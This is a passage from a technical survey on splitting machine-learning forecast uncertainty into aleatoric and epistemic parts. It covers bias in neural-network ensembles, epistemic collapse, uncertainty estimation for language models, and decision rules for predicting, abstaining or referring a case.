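So far the model has been able to represent the truth. When it cannot, the split can count regret as noise, and more data will not correct this. Suppose two inputs are equally common, with a 10% chance of "yes" at one and 90% at the other, but the model gives both the same unknown probability θ. After enough data, the posterior is narrow around one half. Under log loss, T and A are then both about 1 bit and E is about zero. The actual noise at each input is 0.469 bits, so A also includes the whole regret of 0.531 bits. A model with a separate probability for each input would remove that regret, given enough data.

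Alamri and colleagues add a term for this kind of failure. They ask how badly the real distribution p* would do as a forecast if outcomes came from the model's plausible distributions p_θ instead of from reality. For a proper scoring rule with generator φ, the expected loss is

B_φ(p̄, p*) + E + A

The first term, called *grounding*, is the divergence between the predictive distribution p̄ and the real distribution p*. In the example with two inputs, it is 0.737 bits, while E is close to zero. The forecaster can compute E and A from the model, but not the grounding term, because it depends on p*.

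Grounding differs from the true regret because it averages over the outcomes the model predicts instead of real outcomes. Under squared loss both equal the squared distance between the predicted and true means, but under log loss they can differ greatly. If a forecast gives a 1% chance to something impossible, the true regret is only 0.014 bits but the grounding term is infinite. Alamri and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since they want to penalise confident belief in things that have no basis in reality, such as a language model's hallucinations. A forecaster scored by log loss on real outcomes should care about the true regret instead.

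Alamri and colleagues also argue that asking whether uncertainty is reducible is incomplete without asking which resource would reduce it. They borrow a standard division of a trained model's error from statistical learning theory. More computation reduces the error from stopping training before finding the best fit, more data reduces the error from having a finite sample, and a larger model family reduces the error that arises when no model in the current family matches reality.

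One test of the idea used an artificial yes/no problem with a curved boundary between the answers and known true probabilities. Results were averaged over 100 runs at each training-set size. A neural network that could represent the true probabilities was overconfident when trained on small samples. As the data grew, its average uncertainty rose to the correct level and the grounding term shrank towards zero, so more data made the forecasts both more uncertain and better. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however much data it had.

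Another experiment varied the width of the network from 1 to 64 units in each of two hidden layers. With 20,000 examples, networks of width 1 and 2 were far from the truth and too uncertain. Defining aleatoric uncertainty as whatever more data cannot remove would misclassify this excess as noise, since it vanished in the wider networks. With only 200 examples, extra width helped up to a point, after which the networks nearly memorised the data and became overconfident. On one training set of that size, the networks of width 2 and width 64 had the same grounding, although one was more uncertain than reality and the other less, so the level of uncertainty did not indicate which was closer to the truth.

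The experiment measured the total uncertainty of single trained networks, for which the epistemic part, E, is zero by construction. The results show that apparent noise can come from the choice of model, but they don't show how much of the aleatoric part, A, comes from that choice in a typical Bayesian network.

When a question is ambiguous, the user's reply to a clarifying question also removes uncertainty, in this case about what the question means. Vashurin and colleagues note that neither a reply nor a better predictor lowers the residual uncertainty, so abstaining is the only way to avoid the resulting loss.

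### Bias and variance in retrained networks

A model family can contain the truth and still give forecasts that are consistently wrong in one direction. Training usually includes *regularisation*, which favours smoother functions, and with limited data this biases every trained network in the same direction. If a network predicts a mean and a variance, and its mean is off by b at some input, the variance that best fits the data there is σ² + b² instead of the true noise variance σ², so the error appears as noise. Since the networks in an ensemble tend to make the same error, it does not make their predictions differ, and the estimate of E stays low.

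In *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) tested a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, on an artificial regression problem. The curve was hard to learn on the left of the input range, where the data had almost no noise, and easy to learn on the right, where the data were noisy. The ensemble missed the curve on the left, where it reported too much noise and too little epistemic uncertainty.

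They also estimated how much the forecasts would vary if the whole training process were repeated. They drew 20 new datasets and trained 10 networks on each, with different random starts. The networks in a deep ensemble all share one dataset, so the variation among them reflects only random choices in training, and leaves out the variation among these 200 networks that comes from differences between datasets.

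The table compares the variance among the retrained networks with the epistemic estimates of six of the eight methods tested, averaged over the test inputs. The last three methods approximate the posterior over a network's weights in different ways.

| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained networks | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
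| Dropout at prediction time | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 points, the deep ensemble's estimate of E was about a sixth of the variance among the retrained networks. The ensemble's mean was off by 0.147 on average, so its squared error was at least 0.02, or three times that estimate. Resampling the data, which is meant to imitate drawing new data, did not help.

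Jiménez and colleagues conclude that existing methods systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and they advise readers to treat the estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. Their averages support this for the ensembles and for dropout, but not for the three approximate posteriors. At 100 points, all three gave estimates above the reference value, two of them by a factor of 50 or more. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high values to the methods' failure to learn the curve. That may be right, but a user without the reference value could not tell such an estimate from a reliable one, and so could not safely treat it as a lower bound.

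The comparison was repeated on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, with the training data split into 100 separate parts and five networks trained on each. The deep ensemble's uncertainty estimate was too low for at least 70% of the test trips. But most of the variance among the 500 networks came from random choices in training, so the ensemble missed the smaller part, which came from differences in the training data.

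An exact posterior with a correct prior includes bias on average, which qualifies their broader claim that distributions over forecasts cannot include bias because it depends on the unknown truth. For a coin with a flat prior and one flip, the forecast of heads is two thirds after heads and one third after tails. Averaged over the prior, the forecast's squared distance from the true probability is 1/18, of which 1/27 is squared bias and 1/54 is variance. The posterior's E after one flip is also 1/18. Retraining on new datasets would reveal only the 1/54. With no flips, it would reveal nothing, since every forecast would be one half, even though E is at its highest.

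The epistemic estimate leaves out bias when the prior is wrong or the posterior is a poor approximation. Neural networks usually have both problems. Their priors and regularisation are chosen for convenience, and few people could say what beliefs about the function being learned they represent. For these models, bias is worth checking separately, with held-out data or a domain expert.

*Anchoring Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Li, Qiu and Shi, ICML 2026) makes the same criticism of the usual variance formulas, because their aleatoric and epistemic parts both depend only on the model's outputs and so mix real randomness with misspecification. The paper instead measures aleatoric uncertainty from the theoretically optimal predictor and splits the expected risk into model variance, model bias, "optimal spread" and Bayes risk. Terms that refer to the optimal predictor are useful in theory and simulations,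 but that predictor is unknown in real problems, so estimating them requires further assumptions.

### Whether to keep the two words

These results have led to a dispute over the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop both, because researchers use them for more quantities than two words can cover. They find "aleatoric" used for the entropy of the training data, of the evaluation data, and of the forecast after unlimited data, and for the average entropy given θ. They find "epistemic" used for the entropy of the parameters, the long-run fall in the forecast's entropy, and mutual information. For the fair coin flipped once, those three "epistemic" quantities are −0.279, −0.082 and 0.197 bits, so they differ even in sign.

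Alamri and colleagues agree that the literature overloads the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but they think the terms have a clear meaning once one states the loss and the resource that may change. Because more data can raise uncertainty, they prefer to describe the change a resource brings rather than call uncertainty "reducible". They would always report that change alongside the change in grounding.

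Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier (2026) defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. As Alamri and colleagues summarise their argument, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the modelling setup, which may allow more data, extra features or a richer family of models. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. The failures that critics point to would then be flaws in particular formulas or unstated assumptions, not in the distinction.

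All three positions treat reducibility as relative, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued about the labels in engineering. They differ mainly on whether the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do more good than harm. The case for dropping them is strongest where a paper reports a single "epistemic" number and leaves readers to assume that more data would lower it. Others would keep them because people who build forecasting systems have to decide whether to gather more information, and would still need to specify a loss, a data source and a model family under any new vocabulary.

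Alamri and colleagues avoid calling mutual information epistemic because nothing in its formula refers to learning. This is a good objection to treating E as the part of the risk that data would remove, but not to reading E as expected regret, which requires only a posterior and a loss. In Young's example, the forecaster in region B expects to lose one bit more than someone who knows the hidden bit, even if no one can ever collect a label there.

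## Estimating the parts in neural networks and language models

The worked examples so far used posteriors simple enough to average over exactly. A neural network has thousands to billions of weights, and nobody can integrate exactly over their posterior, so practitioners average over a few sampled models instead.

### From a handful of models to T, A and E

As before, let h(q) be the expected loss of the best action when outcomes follow q. For a yes/no outcome with probability q of "yes", that is the entropy under log loss, q(1 − q) under squared loss and the smaller of q and 1 − q under 0/1 loss. The procedure for one input is then:

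1. Draw M parameter values, θ₁ to θ_M, from the posterior or an approximation to it.
2. Compute each model's forecast, p_m = p(y | x, θ_m).
3. Average the M forecasts to get p̄, and take h(p̄) as the estimate of T.
4. Compute h(p_m) for each model separately, and average these values to estimate A.
5. Subtract A from T to estimate E.

Suppose five networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.7.

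| | Probability of "yes" | Squared loss | Log loss (bits) | 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.469 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.722 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.881 | 0.3 |
| Model 4 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.469 | 0.1 |
| Model 5 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.722 | 0.2 |
| T (loss of the averaged forecast) | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.881 | 0.30 |
| A (average of the five losses) | | 0.142 | 0.653 | 0.18 |
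| E = T − A | | 0.068 | 0.229 | 0.12 |

Model 5 accounts for most of E. It is the only model that would guess "no", so under 0/1 loss it is the only one for which the joint guess of "yes" is a mistake. Under model 5, that mistake raises the expected loss by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which adds 0.6/5 = 0.12 to E. Under squared loss, removing model 5 would cut E from 0.068 to 0.007. With so few models, E can change by a factor of ten depending on whether the sample includes one that disagrees with the rest.

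For networks that output a mean and a variance, the squared-loss formulas given earlier apply, with averages over the M networks.

### Errors from using few models

If the models are independent draws from the posterior, the estimate of A is right on average, because A is itself an average over the posterior. The estimate of T, h(p̄), is too low on average, because h is concave and p̄ varies around the true posterior average. The estimate of E = T − A is therefore also too low on average, whatever the loss.

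Under squared loss, the estimate of E from M models is on average (M − 1)/M of the true posterior variance, or half of it with two models. Multiplying the estimate by M/(M − 1) corrects this, as with an ordinary sample variance. For the five networks, E becomes 0.068 × 5/4 = 0.085 and T becomes 0.227.

Log loss has no such fixed factor. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that the average shortfall is the expected divergence KL(p̄ ‖ p∞), where p∞ is the forecast from infinitely many draws. They correct for most of it with the *jackknife*, which recomputes T with each model left out in turn:

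corrected T = M × T − (M − 1) × average of the leave-one-out values of T

For the five networks, this gives 5 × 0.8813 − 4 × 0.8656 = 0.944 bits, so E rises from 0.229 to 0.291 bits. Under 0/1 loss the jackknife changes nothing here, because "yes" remains the best guess whichever model is left out. Christensen and colleagues warn that the correction can fail with few models, especially when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. It also doesn't reduce the chance variation from which models were drawn, so the corrected value still depends heavily on model 5.

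Using few models also limits how large the estimated mutual information can be. Under log loss, the estimate of E is the information that the outcome gives about which of the M models made the forecast, so it cannot exceed log M. With five models the estimate is at most 2.32 bits, although with 100 categories the true value could be as high as 6.64 bits. A threshold for E that suits an ensemble of five may therefore not suit one of twenty.

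### What the sampled models represent

The quality of the draws in step 1 limits the accuracy of the procedure. The table lists common sources of models, following the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg. A "solution" here is a region of weight values that fit the data well. Large networks have many such regions, separated by weights that fit poorly.

| Source of models | What differs between them | Main drawback |
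|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Weights, sampled by a simulated walk through the posterior itself | Too slow for large networks |
| Variational inference | Weights, drawn from a simple distribution fitted to the posterior | Usually describes one solution |
| Laplace approximation | Weights, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the trained network, with a width set by the curvature of the loss | Describes one solution, often for the last layer only |
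| Dropout at prediction time | Which units are switched off | Stays near one solution, and the dropout rate sets the size of the uncertainty |
| Deep ensemble | The random seed used in training | Needs M full training runs |

Deep ensembles, usually of five networks, are the most common reference method, partly because separate training runs reach different solutions. But they have the weakest formal link to a posterior, because their members differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

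*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) relates that kind of disagreement to mutual information. It starts from the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly gives the training examples random weights and retrains the model. Jain and Bates proved that the mutual information computed from the retrained models approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow, provided the model can represent the truth and the data identify its parameters. Both values then shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. For a coin of any bias, both are about 1/(2n) nats.

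The bootstrap estimate is the sum of a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the seed. Jain and Bates measured both on four classification tasks and compared them with an ordinary deep ensemble. The last two columns give average sizes relative to the seed part.

| Task | Training examples | Data part | Deep ensemble's E |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
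| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| AG News (articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

A deep ensemble therefore recovers most of the seed part and leaves out the data part. In these figures, its estimate is nearly 90% of the bootstrap total for CIFAR-10 but only about half for the skin lesions, which have by far the fewest examples. One small dataset is weak evidence, but a larger shortfall on small datasets would be worrying because E matters most when data are scarce.

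Jain and Bates regard the result as a justification for ensembles because the seed part was the larger one in every task. The proof doesn't quite support this, because it assumes that the data identify the parameters. In that case every successful training run ends at the same best fit, so the seed part would be zero. The seed part dominates in real networks, so they fall outside the proof's conditions, which Jain and Bates acknowledge may be unrealistic for deep networks.

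Young gives a case in which the seed part depends on an arbitrary setting. A linear model with 60 weights is trained on only 20 noise-free examples. Training fits the examples exactly and leaves unchanged the part of the starting weights that the examples don't determine. The ensemble's variance at a new input is then proportional to the squared scale of the starting weights, while the correct posterior variance is proportional to the squared scale of the prior. Doubling the starting scale quadruples the ensemble's E, even with the same data and prior. The two variances agree only if the scales match. Ensembles also miss any error that all their members share, as the earlier retraining experiments showed.

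### Epistemic collapse

In experiments, larger networks often have lower E than smaller ones trained on the same data, which researchers call *epistemic collapse*. One would expect the opposite, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten simple networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, and did the same with dropout. On CIFAR-10, E was low for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to peak. These networks were no less accurate than smaller ones, so accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. Using their E to tell house numbers from the kinds of photographs in the training data was also worse than chance.

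Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and treated each group's averaged prediction as that of a single model. As the groups got larger, their averages became more similar, so disagreement between groups shrank towards zero even though the networks within each group disagreed as much as before. Kirsch proposes that a wide network does something similar internally by averaging over many units that would disagree if they were separate, which would reduce the disagreement between wide networks.

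To test this, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network trained on handwritten digits, by choosing which weights each would keep. Their predictions disagreed nearly as much as those of ten wide networks trained separately. This fits the hidden-ensemble idea but is weak evidence for it, because the procedure selected sets of weights that were as different as possible, and Kirsch says other explanations remain open. In the same experiments, wider networks had lower E but were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, so E can shrink sharply without becoming worse at ranking inputs.

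Young's hidden-bit example shows the same effect in an extreme form. In the noisy version, the correct E is 0.368 nats, and a faithful sample of models would contain some that forecast 0.1 and others that forecast 0.9. Young trained eight small networks on many simulated problems of this kind. A forecast of 0.5 minimizes the expected log loss, and every network learned it. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because each network had come to approximate the whole predictive distribution well. The result applies to networks trained across many problems to forecast from the data they are shown, and less directly to an ensemble trained once on a single dataset.

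Christensen and colleagues identify a cause unrelated to training. With a finite number of models, some combinations of A and E are impossible. If five models are each completely certain of "yes" or "no", A is zero and the only possible splits are 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, which give an E of 0, 0.722 or 0.971 bits. Any value in between requires at least one model to be unsure, which adds to A. Christensen and colleagues also prove that, for yes/no outcomes and a given low T, A is smallest when every model but one is certain. The table shows the case where four models are certain of "yes" and the fifth is less certain.

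| Fifth model's probability of "no" | T (bits) | A | E | E as a share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.200 | 0.269 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.048 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 22% |

These are E's largest possible shares of T at each level of T. When the averaged forecast is 99.8% "yes", as in the last row, at least 78% of the reported uncertainty must be aleatoric, regardless of the true split. For the same forecast, E's share can reach about 42% with twenty models. It can reach 100% with 500 models, because one could be certain of "no" while the rest are certain of "yes".

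Larger networks usually make more confident forecasts, so they move towards the bottom of this table. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of image classifiers with 4 to 41 million weights, and E fell to about 20% of T in the largest. The ceiling limits only E's share of T, and an ensemble's share can be well below it. The ceiling doesn't explain why disagreement itself is so small when a large network has seen little data, and Christensen and colleagues describe it as one cause among several.

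They also report that E rises as an ensemble grows, but much of the rise comes from small-sample bias. After the jackknife correction, average E was mostly flat as they added networks, except when there were fewer networks than categories. Adding members gives a better estimate of how much such networks disagree, but it does not remedy collapse, because if the networks disagree too little, the estimate converges to the wrong value. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports such a case. The ensemble members gave nearly the same predictions even when the inputs changed and errors grew, and the ensemble improved log loss by less than 3%.

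### Stand-ins for the posterior of a language model

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) explains why these methods are hard to use on large language models. An ensemble would require several full training runs. Dropout sampling requires a model trained with dropout, and the models studied in the paper were trained without it. The Laplace approximation needs the curvature of the loss on the training data, and developers rarely release that data.

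The most common stand-in for posterior draws is to ask one model the same question many times. Different wordings can express the same answer, so researchers group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, called *semantic entropy*. Since epistemic uncertainty E is always zero for a single model, semantic entropy estimates that model's total uncertainty T, even where people use it as a sign of what the model does not know. In their clarification experiments, Vashurin and colleagues instead treated several different language models as if they were posterior draws.

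Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain when these two stand-ins can work by comparing them with the true regret under log loss, KL(p* ‖ p), where p* is the real distribution of answers and p is the model's. If a question has one right answer, the regret is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that gives no answer more than 50% must then have a regret of at least 1 bit, so high entropy guarantees high regret. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low regret, because the model may be confidently wrong, but a model with a low average loss cannot be confidently wrong often.

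This link disappears when several answers are right. Suppose a model gives "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" a probability of one third each. This forecast is nearly perfect if the question asks for any one component of the fire triangle, but it has a regret of 1.58 bits if the question has only one right answer. No function of the forecast alone can distinguish the two cases. Disagreement between models has a similar problem. If three models are each certain of a different answer, mutual information is at its maximum, even though the average of their forecasts is exactly right when the three answers are equally common.

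That argument is weaker against mutual information than against entropy. It shows that E can differ from the true regret on a particular question, as any expected value can. If the three models were posterior draws, E would still be the forecaster's expected regret. In practice, however, three language models from different companies are not posterior draws, and their disagreement partly reflects different training data and design.

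Tomov and colleagues tested the methods on questions with known answer distributions p*, which they estimated by counting how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. For a princess in *Frozen*, for example, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, giving 67% and 33%. They built two datasets of ambiguous questions this way, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553, and compared them with TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), each in two versions. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks two questions in the same order as the true regret does, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover the six models.

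| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear predictor trained on the model's internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Mutual information had been the most consistent method, but on MAQA* it did no better than chance. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods gave lower uncertainty scores where regret was higher. This makes sense, because a model that is very sure of one answer to such a question has missed the others. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) similarly found that uncertainty methods worked best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. Scores were too high for questions with several valid answers and too low for unclear questions.

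The high scores on TriviaQA are partly built in, because entropy and regret both come from the same forecast. On the ambiguous questions, log loss against p* may be the wrong loss. A user who asks for a princess in *Frozen* is probably happy with "Elsa" every time, but that answer gets a large log loss because it leaves out Anna. The counts are also only a substitute for the real distribution. They agreed well with counts from other text collections, but Tomov and colleagues note that no one has shown that a language model would approach them with unlimited data. Despite these objections, their main result still holds as a warning that high entropy or high disagreement can't be read as ignorance without knowing how ambiguous the question is.

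### Estimating E from one gradient

Grünefeld and colleagues avoid sampling altogether. Let θ* be the trained weights, p(θ) the probability that weights θ give to a particular answer, and g the gradient of p at θ*, which measures how much p changes with a small change in each weight. For weights close to θ*,

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*)

Under squared loss, the epistemic part E is the posterior variance of the predicted probability p(θ). This variance is approximately gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of p(θ) with respect to the weights and Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. Σ cannot be computed for a large language model, so the method treats every weight as equally uncertain and independent of the others, which makes E proportional to ‖g‖², the sum of the squared entries of g. For an answer of several words, the same formula is applied to the average probability of its tokens (the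 pieces of text the model generates). The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

They defend this strong assumption by arguing that the alternatives may be worse. Without the training data, one has to estimate Σ from other text. In a test on newsgroup posts, where they had the training data, the plain gradient norm had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the full calculation. Estimating Σ from posts on a single topic gave correlations of only 0.920 to 0.962 and made the model look too certain about that topic.

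They also compared the gradient norm with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small classification problems, where rank correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Agreement was worst for middle-sized networks and recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights. On a regression problem with a curved relationship, the Laplace approximation did much better than the gradient norm (0.97 against 0.81). The language models in the main test have at least a billion weights, so applying the method to them is an extrapolation.

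That test measured how well each method predicts whether a language model's answer is correct, using AUROC averaged over four models. The P(True) method prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is right.

| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| "Aleatoric" estimate, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic estimate, ‖g‖² | 0.52 | 0.55 |
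| Both estimates combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. The combined estimate did best on these questions, while the epistemic estimate was close to chance on TriviaQA, which asks for plain facts. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can be wrong about a fact without any conflict over it in its weights. The estimates took 46 to 107 times less computing time than the baselines, but even the best score was modest. Results also varied so much between models that the researchers advise against relying on the method for individual answers.

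Semantic entropy scored 0.55 on TriviaQA here, compared with at least 0.73 in the tests by Tomov and colleagues. The two studies used different models and different targets, correctness in one and regret in the other, so a method's score on a dataset is hard to interpret without those details.

The label "aleatoric" in the table is also doubtful. The derivation assumes that p(θ*) equals the posterior average of p, but in that case p(1 − p) is T under squared loss, not A. In the five-network example, 0.7 × 0.3 gives 0.21 for T, while A is only 0.142. Subtracting E would give A, but this isn't possible here because the true scale of ‖g‖² depends on the unknown variance of the weights. That variance also differs between models. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a predictor of correctness on the estimates from three models and applied it to the fourth, the predictor did no better than chance.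 The gradient norm can rank one model's answers by uncertainty, but it does not give a loss to compare with the loss from abstaining.

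## Deciding whether to predict, abstain or find out more

When T, A and E are in units of loss, a forecaster can compare the expected loss from predicting at an input with the loss from the alternatives. Both the decision and the relevance of the split depend on which alternatives are available.

### A fixed cost of abstaining

Suppose that abstaining always costs ε. The Bayes action at input x has an expected loss of T(x, D), so the cheaper choice is to

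predict if T(x, D) ≤ ε, and abstain if T(x, D) > ε.

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived for pattern recognition in 1970, taking the probabilities of the outcomes as known. Franc and Paplham show that the same rule is best for a forecaster who has only a posterior. Each input adds T to the expected total loss if the forecaster predicts and ε if the forecaster abstains, so the total is smallest when the forecaster chooses the option with the smaller loss at every input.

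Under 0/1 loss, with a loss of ε for abstaining, the forecaster abstains when the most likely category has a probability below 1 − ε. With K categories, that probability is always at least 1/K, so the forecaster never abstains if ε is above 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for a yes/no outcome.

Chow's rule does not use the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Inputs 1 and 2 in the earlier three-input example have the same T, so at any ε the forecaster either predicts on both or abstains on both, even though under 0/1 loss none of the expected loss is epistemic at input 1 and 80% is epistemic at input 2. With a fixed ε, abstaining incurs the same loss whatever the source of the uncertainty.

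Epistemic uncertainty still affects the decision, because it is part of T. In the linear regression with ten observations, T at x = 3 is 1.91, of which 1 is noise. If the loss from abstaining is 1.5, the forecaster should abstain. Someone who fitted a single line and treated it as the truth would calculate an expected loss of 1 and predict. Franc and Paplham call this the plug-in approach, and it is reasonable only when there are enough data for E to be negligible.

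### Abstaining on expected regret

Franc and Paplham also consider a forecaster who pays only for regret. Write a_θ for the best action of someone who knows θ. If the forecaster takes action a and the outcome is y, the cost is

ℓ(a, y) − ℓ(a_θ, y)

Abstaining carries a fixed penalty δ. Their theorem shows that the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by taking the Bayes action when E(x, D) ≤ δ and abstaining otherwise.

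The proof first fixes the inputs on which the forecaster predicts. The term ℓ(a_θ, y) doesn't depend on a, so the best action is still the Bayes action, which minimises expected loss under the predictive distribution. With that action, the posterior average of the excess loss at x is E, so the forecaster decides whether to predict at x by comparing E with δ.

The theorem looks like a rival to Chow's rule, but it is a special case of it. Add ℓ(a_θ, y) to the cost of predicting and to the cost of abstaining. The forecaster has no influence over this term, so the comparison comes out the same way. Predicting now costs ℓ(a, y), the ordinary loss, and abstaining costs ℓ(a_θ, y) + δ. On average these are T and A + δ, and

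T > A + δ exactly when E > δ.

Abstaining when E exceeds δ is therefore Chow's rule with a loss of A + δ for abstaining, which varies from input to input. This is the forecaster's expected loss, including the fee, from handing the case to someone who knows θ, if that person charges a fee of δ and the forecaster bears the loss from their prediction.

The equivalence helps a forecaster judge when to use the epistemic rule. At input 1 the rule is to predict, although the guess is no better than a coin toss, because someone who knew θ would do no better. This is sensible if the only alternative is to consult such a person, but not if the forecaster could abstain at a loss below 0.5. Franc and Paplham present the acceptance of noisy inputs as an intended feature, which makes sense when the alternative is a referral.

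### Choosing among three options

Many forecasters can both abstain and consult someone. The expected costs at an input are then T for predicting, ε for abstaining and A + δ for referring the case to someone who knows θ. Suppose the loss is 0/1, abstaining costs 0.35 and a consultation costs 0.2. For the three inputs, the costs are:

| Input | Predict (T) | Abstain (ε) | Refer (A + δ) | Cheapest |
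|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.7 | Abstain |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.3 | Refer |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Predict |

If the three inputs are equally common, this policy has an expected loss of 0.30 per case. The expected loss is 0.317 for a forecaster who can only predict or abstain, 0.35 for one who can only predict or refer, and 0.417 for one who always predicts.

The split is useful at input 2, where referring removes a loss of 0.4 for a fee of 0.2. If the fee were above 0.25, abstaining would be better there. If the fee were ε or more, referring would not be better than abstaining at any input, because A can't be negative.

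The decision in each case depends on how large E is compared with the fee, not on the epistemic share of T. If T is 0.01 and all of it is epistemic, a consultation could save at most 0.01.

Other alternatives remove other parts of the loss. Waiting for the outcome removes all of T, if the decision can wait, and a reply to a clarifying question removes much of the specification part of A. A sharper scan changes the input and may lower both A and E. The forecaster subtracts each alternative's penalty from the loss it would remove, then takes the alternative with the largest positive difference, or predicts if no difference is positive. When every alternative removes the whole loss, as dropping the case does, the forecaster only needs to know T.

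If the person consulted can abstain with a loss of 0.35, knowing θ at input 3 is worth 0.025 instead of zero. A referral that adds 0.2 to the loss is still not worthwhile there, but one that adds 0.01 would be.

### The rules on simulated data

Franc and Paplham compared the rules on a regression problem where they could compute everything exactly. In each trial they drew the coefficients of a cubic curve from a normal prior, with variance 1 for the intercept and 0.1 for the others. The inputs and the noise were as in their earlier straight-line example, so the noise increased from left to right over nearly all the data. The forecaster knew the prior and the noise variance but not the coefficients.

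They ranked inputs by T, by E, and by the noise variance that a plug-in forecaster would use. They plotted average regret on the accepted inputs against coverage and scored each ranking by the area under its curve, with lower being better. They repeated this for training sets of various sizes and averaged over 3,000 trials.

Ranking by E gave the lowest area at every dataset size. With little data, ranking by T did almost as well, because most of T was epistemic. As the data grew, E shrank and T became mostly noise, so the results for T moved closer to those of a rule based only on noise.

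The two rules give different results because, with plenty of data, ranking by total uncertainty T favours the low-noise inputs on the far left, where observations are scarce and the fitted curve is unreliable. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty E favours the middle of the data, even though the noise there is greater.

The experiment checks the theorem more than it tests whether E is useful in practice. The forecaster had the right prior and the score was regret, so E had to do best on average. By the same argument, T would have done best if the score had been total loss on the accepted inputs. Franc and Paplham leave real tasks, where the posterior is only approximate, to future work.

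### Limits on both risk and regret

Some forecasters have to meet targets instead of paying stated prices. A clinic might want the average loss on the cases it handles to stay below one limit, and the excess over what an ideal predictor would achieve to stay below another. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, work out which cases to accept. They look for the largest coverage with a selective risk of at most r and a selective regret of at most γ, and prove that the best policy is to accept an input when

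(1 − λ) A*(x) + λ E*(x) ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some weight λ between 1/2 and 1. These are the true noise and true regret, not the model's estimates of them.

To see why, suppose the best policy accepts a share ρ of inputs, and write C(x) for the probability that a policy accepts x. For the best policy, the two limits mean that the average of C(x)T*(x) over all inputs is at most rρ and the average of C(x)E*(x) is at most γρ. No policy that satisfies these two caps can accept a share larger than ρ. If one did, dividing these averages by its larger coverage would show that it also met the original limits, which contradicts the assumption that the best policy accepts only ρ.

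The problem is now to maximise the average of C(x) under two caps that are linear in C. The standard method attaches a price to each cap, ν_r for risk and ν_γ for regret, neither of them negative. The best policy then minimises the average of

C(x) [ν_r T*(x) + ν_γ E*(x) − 1]

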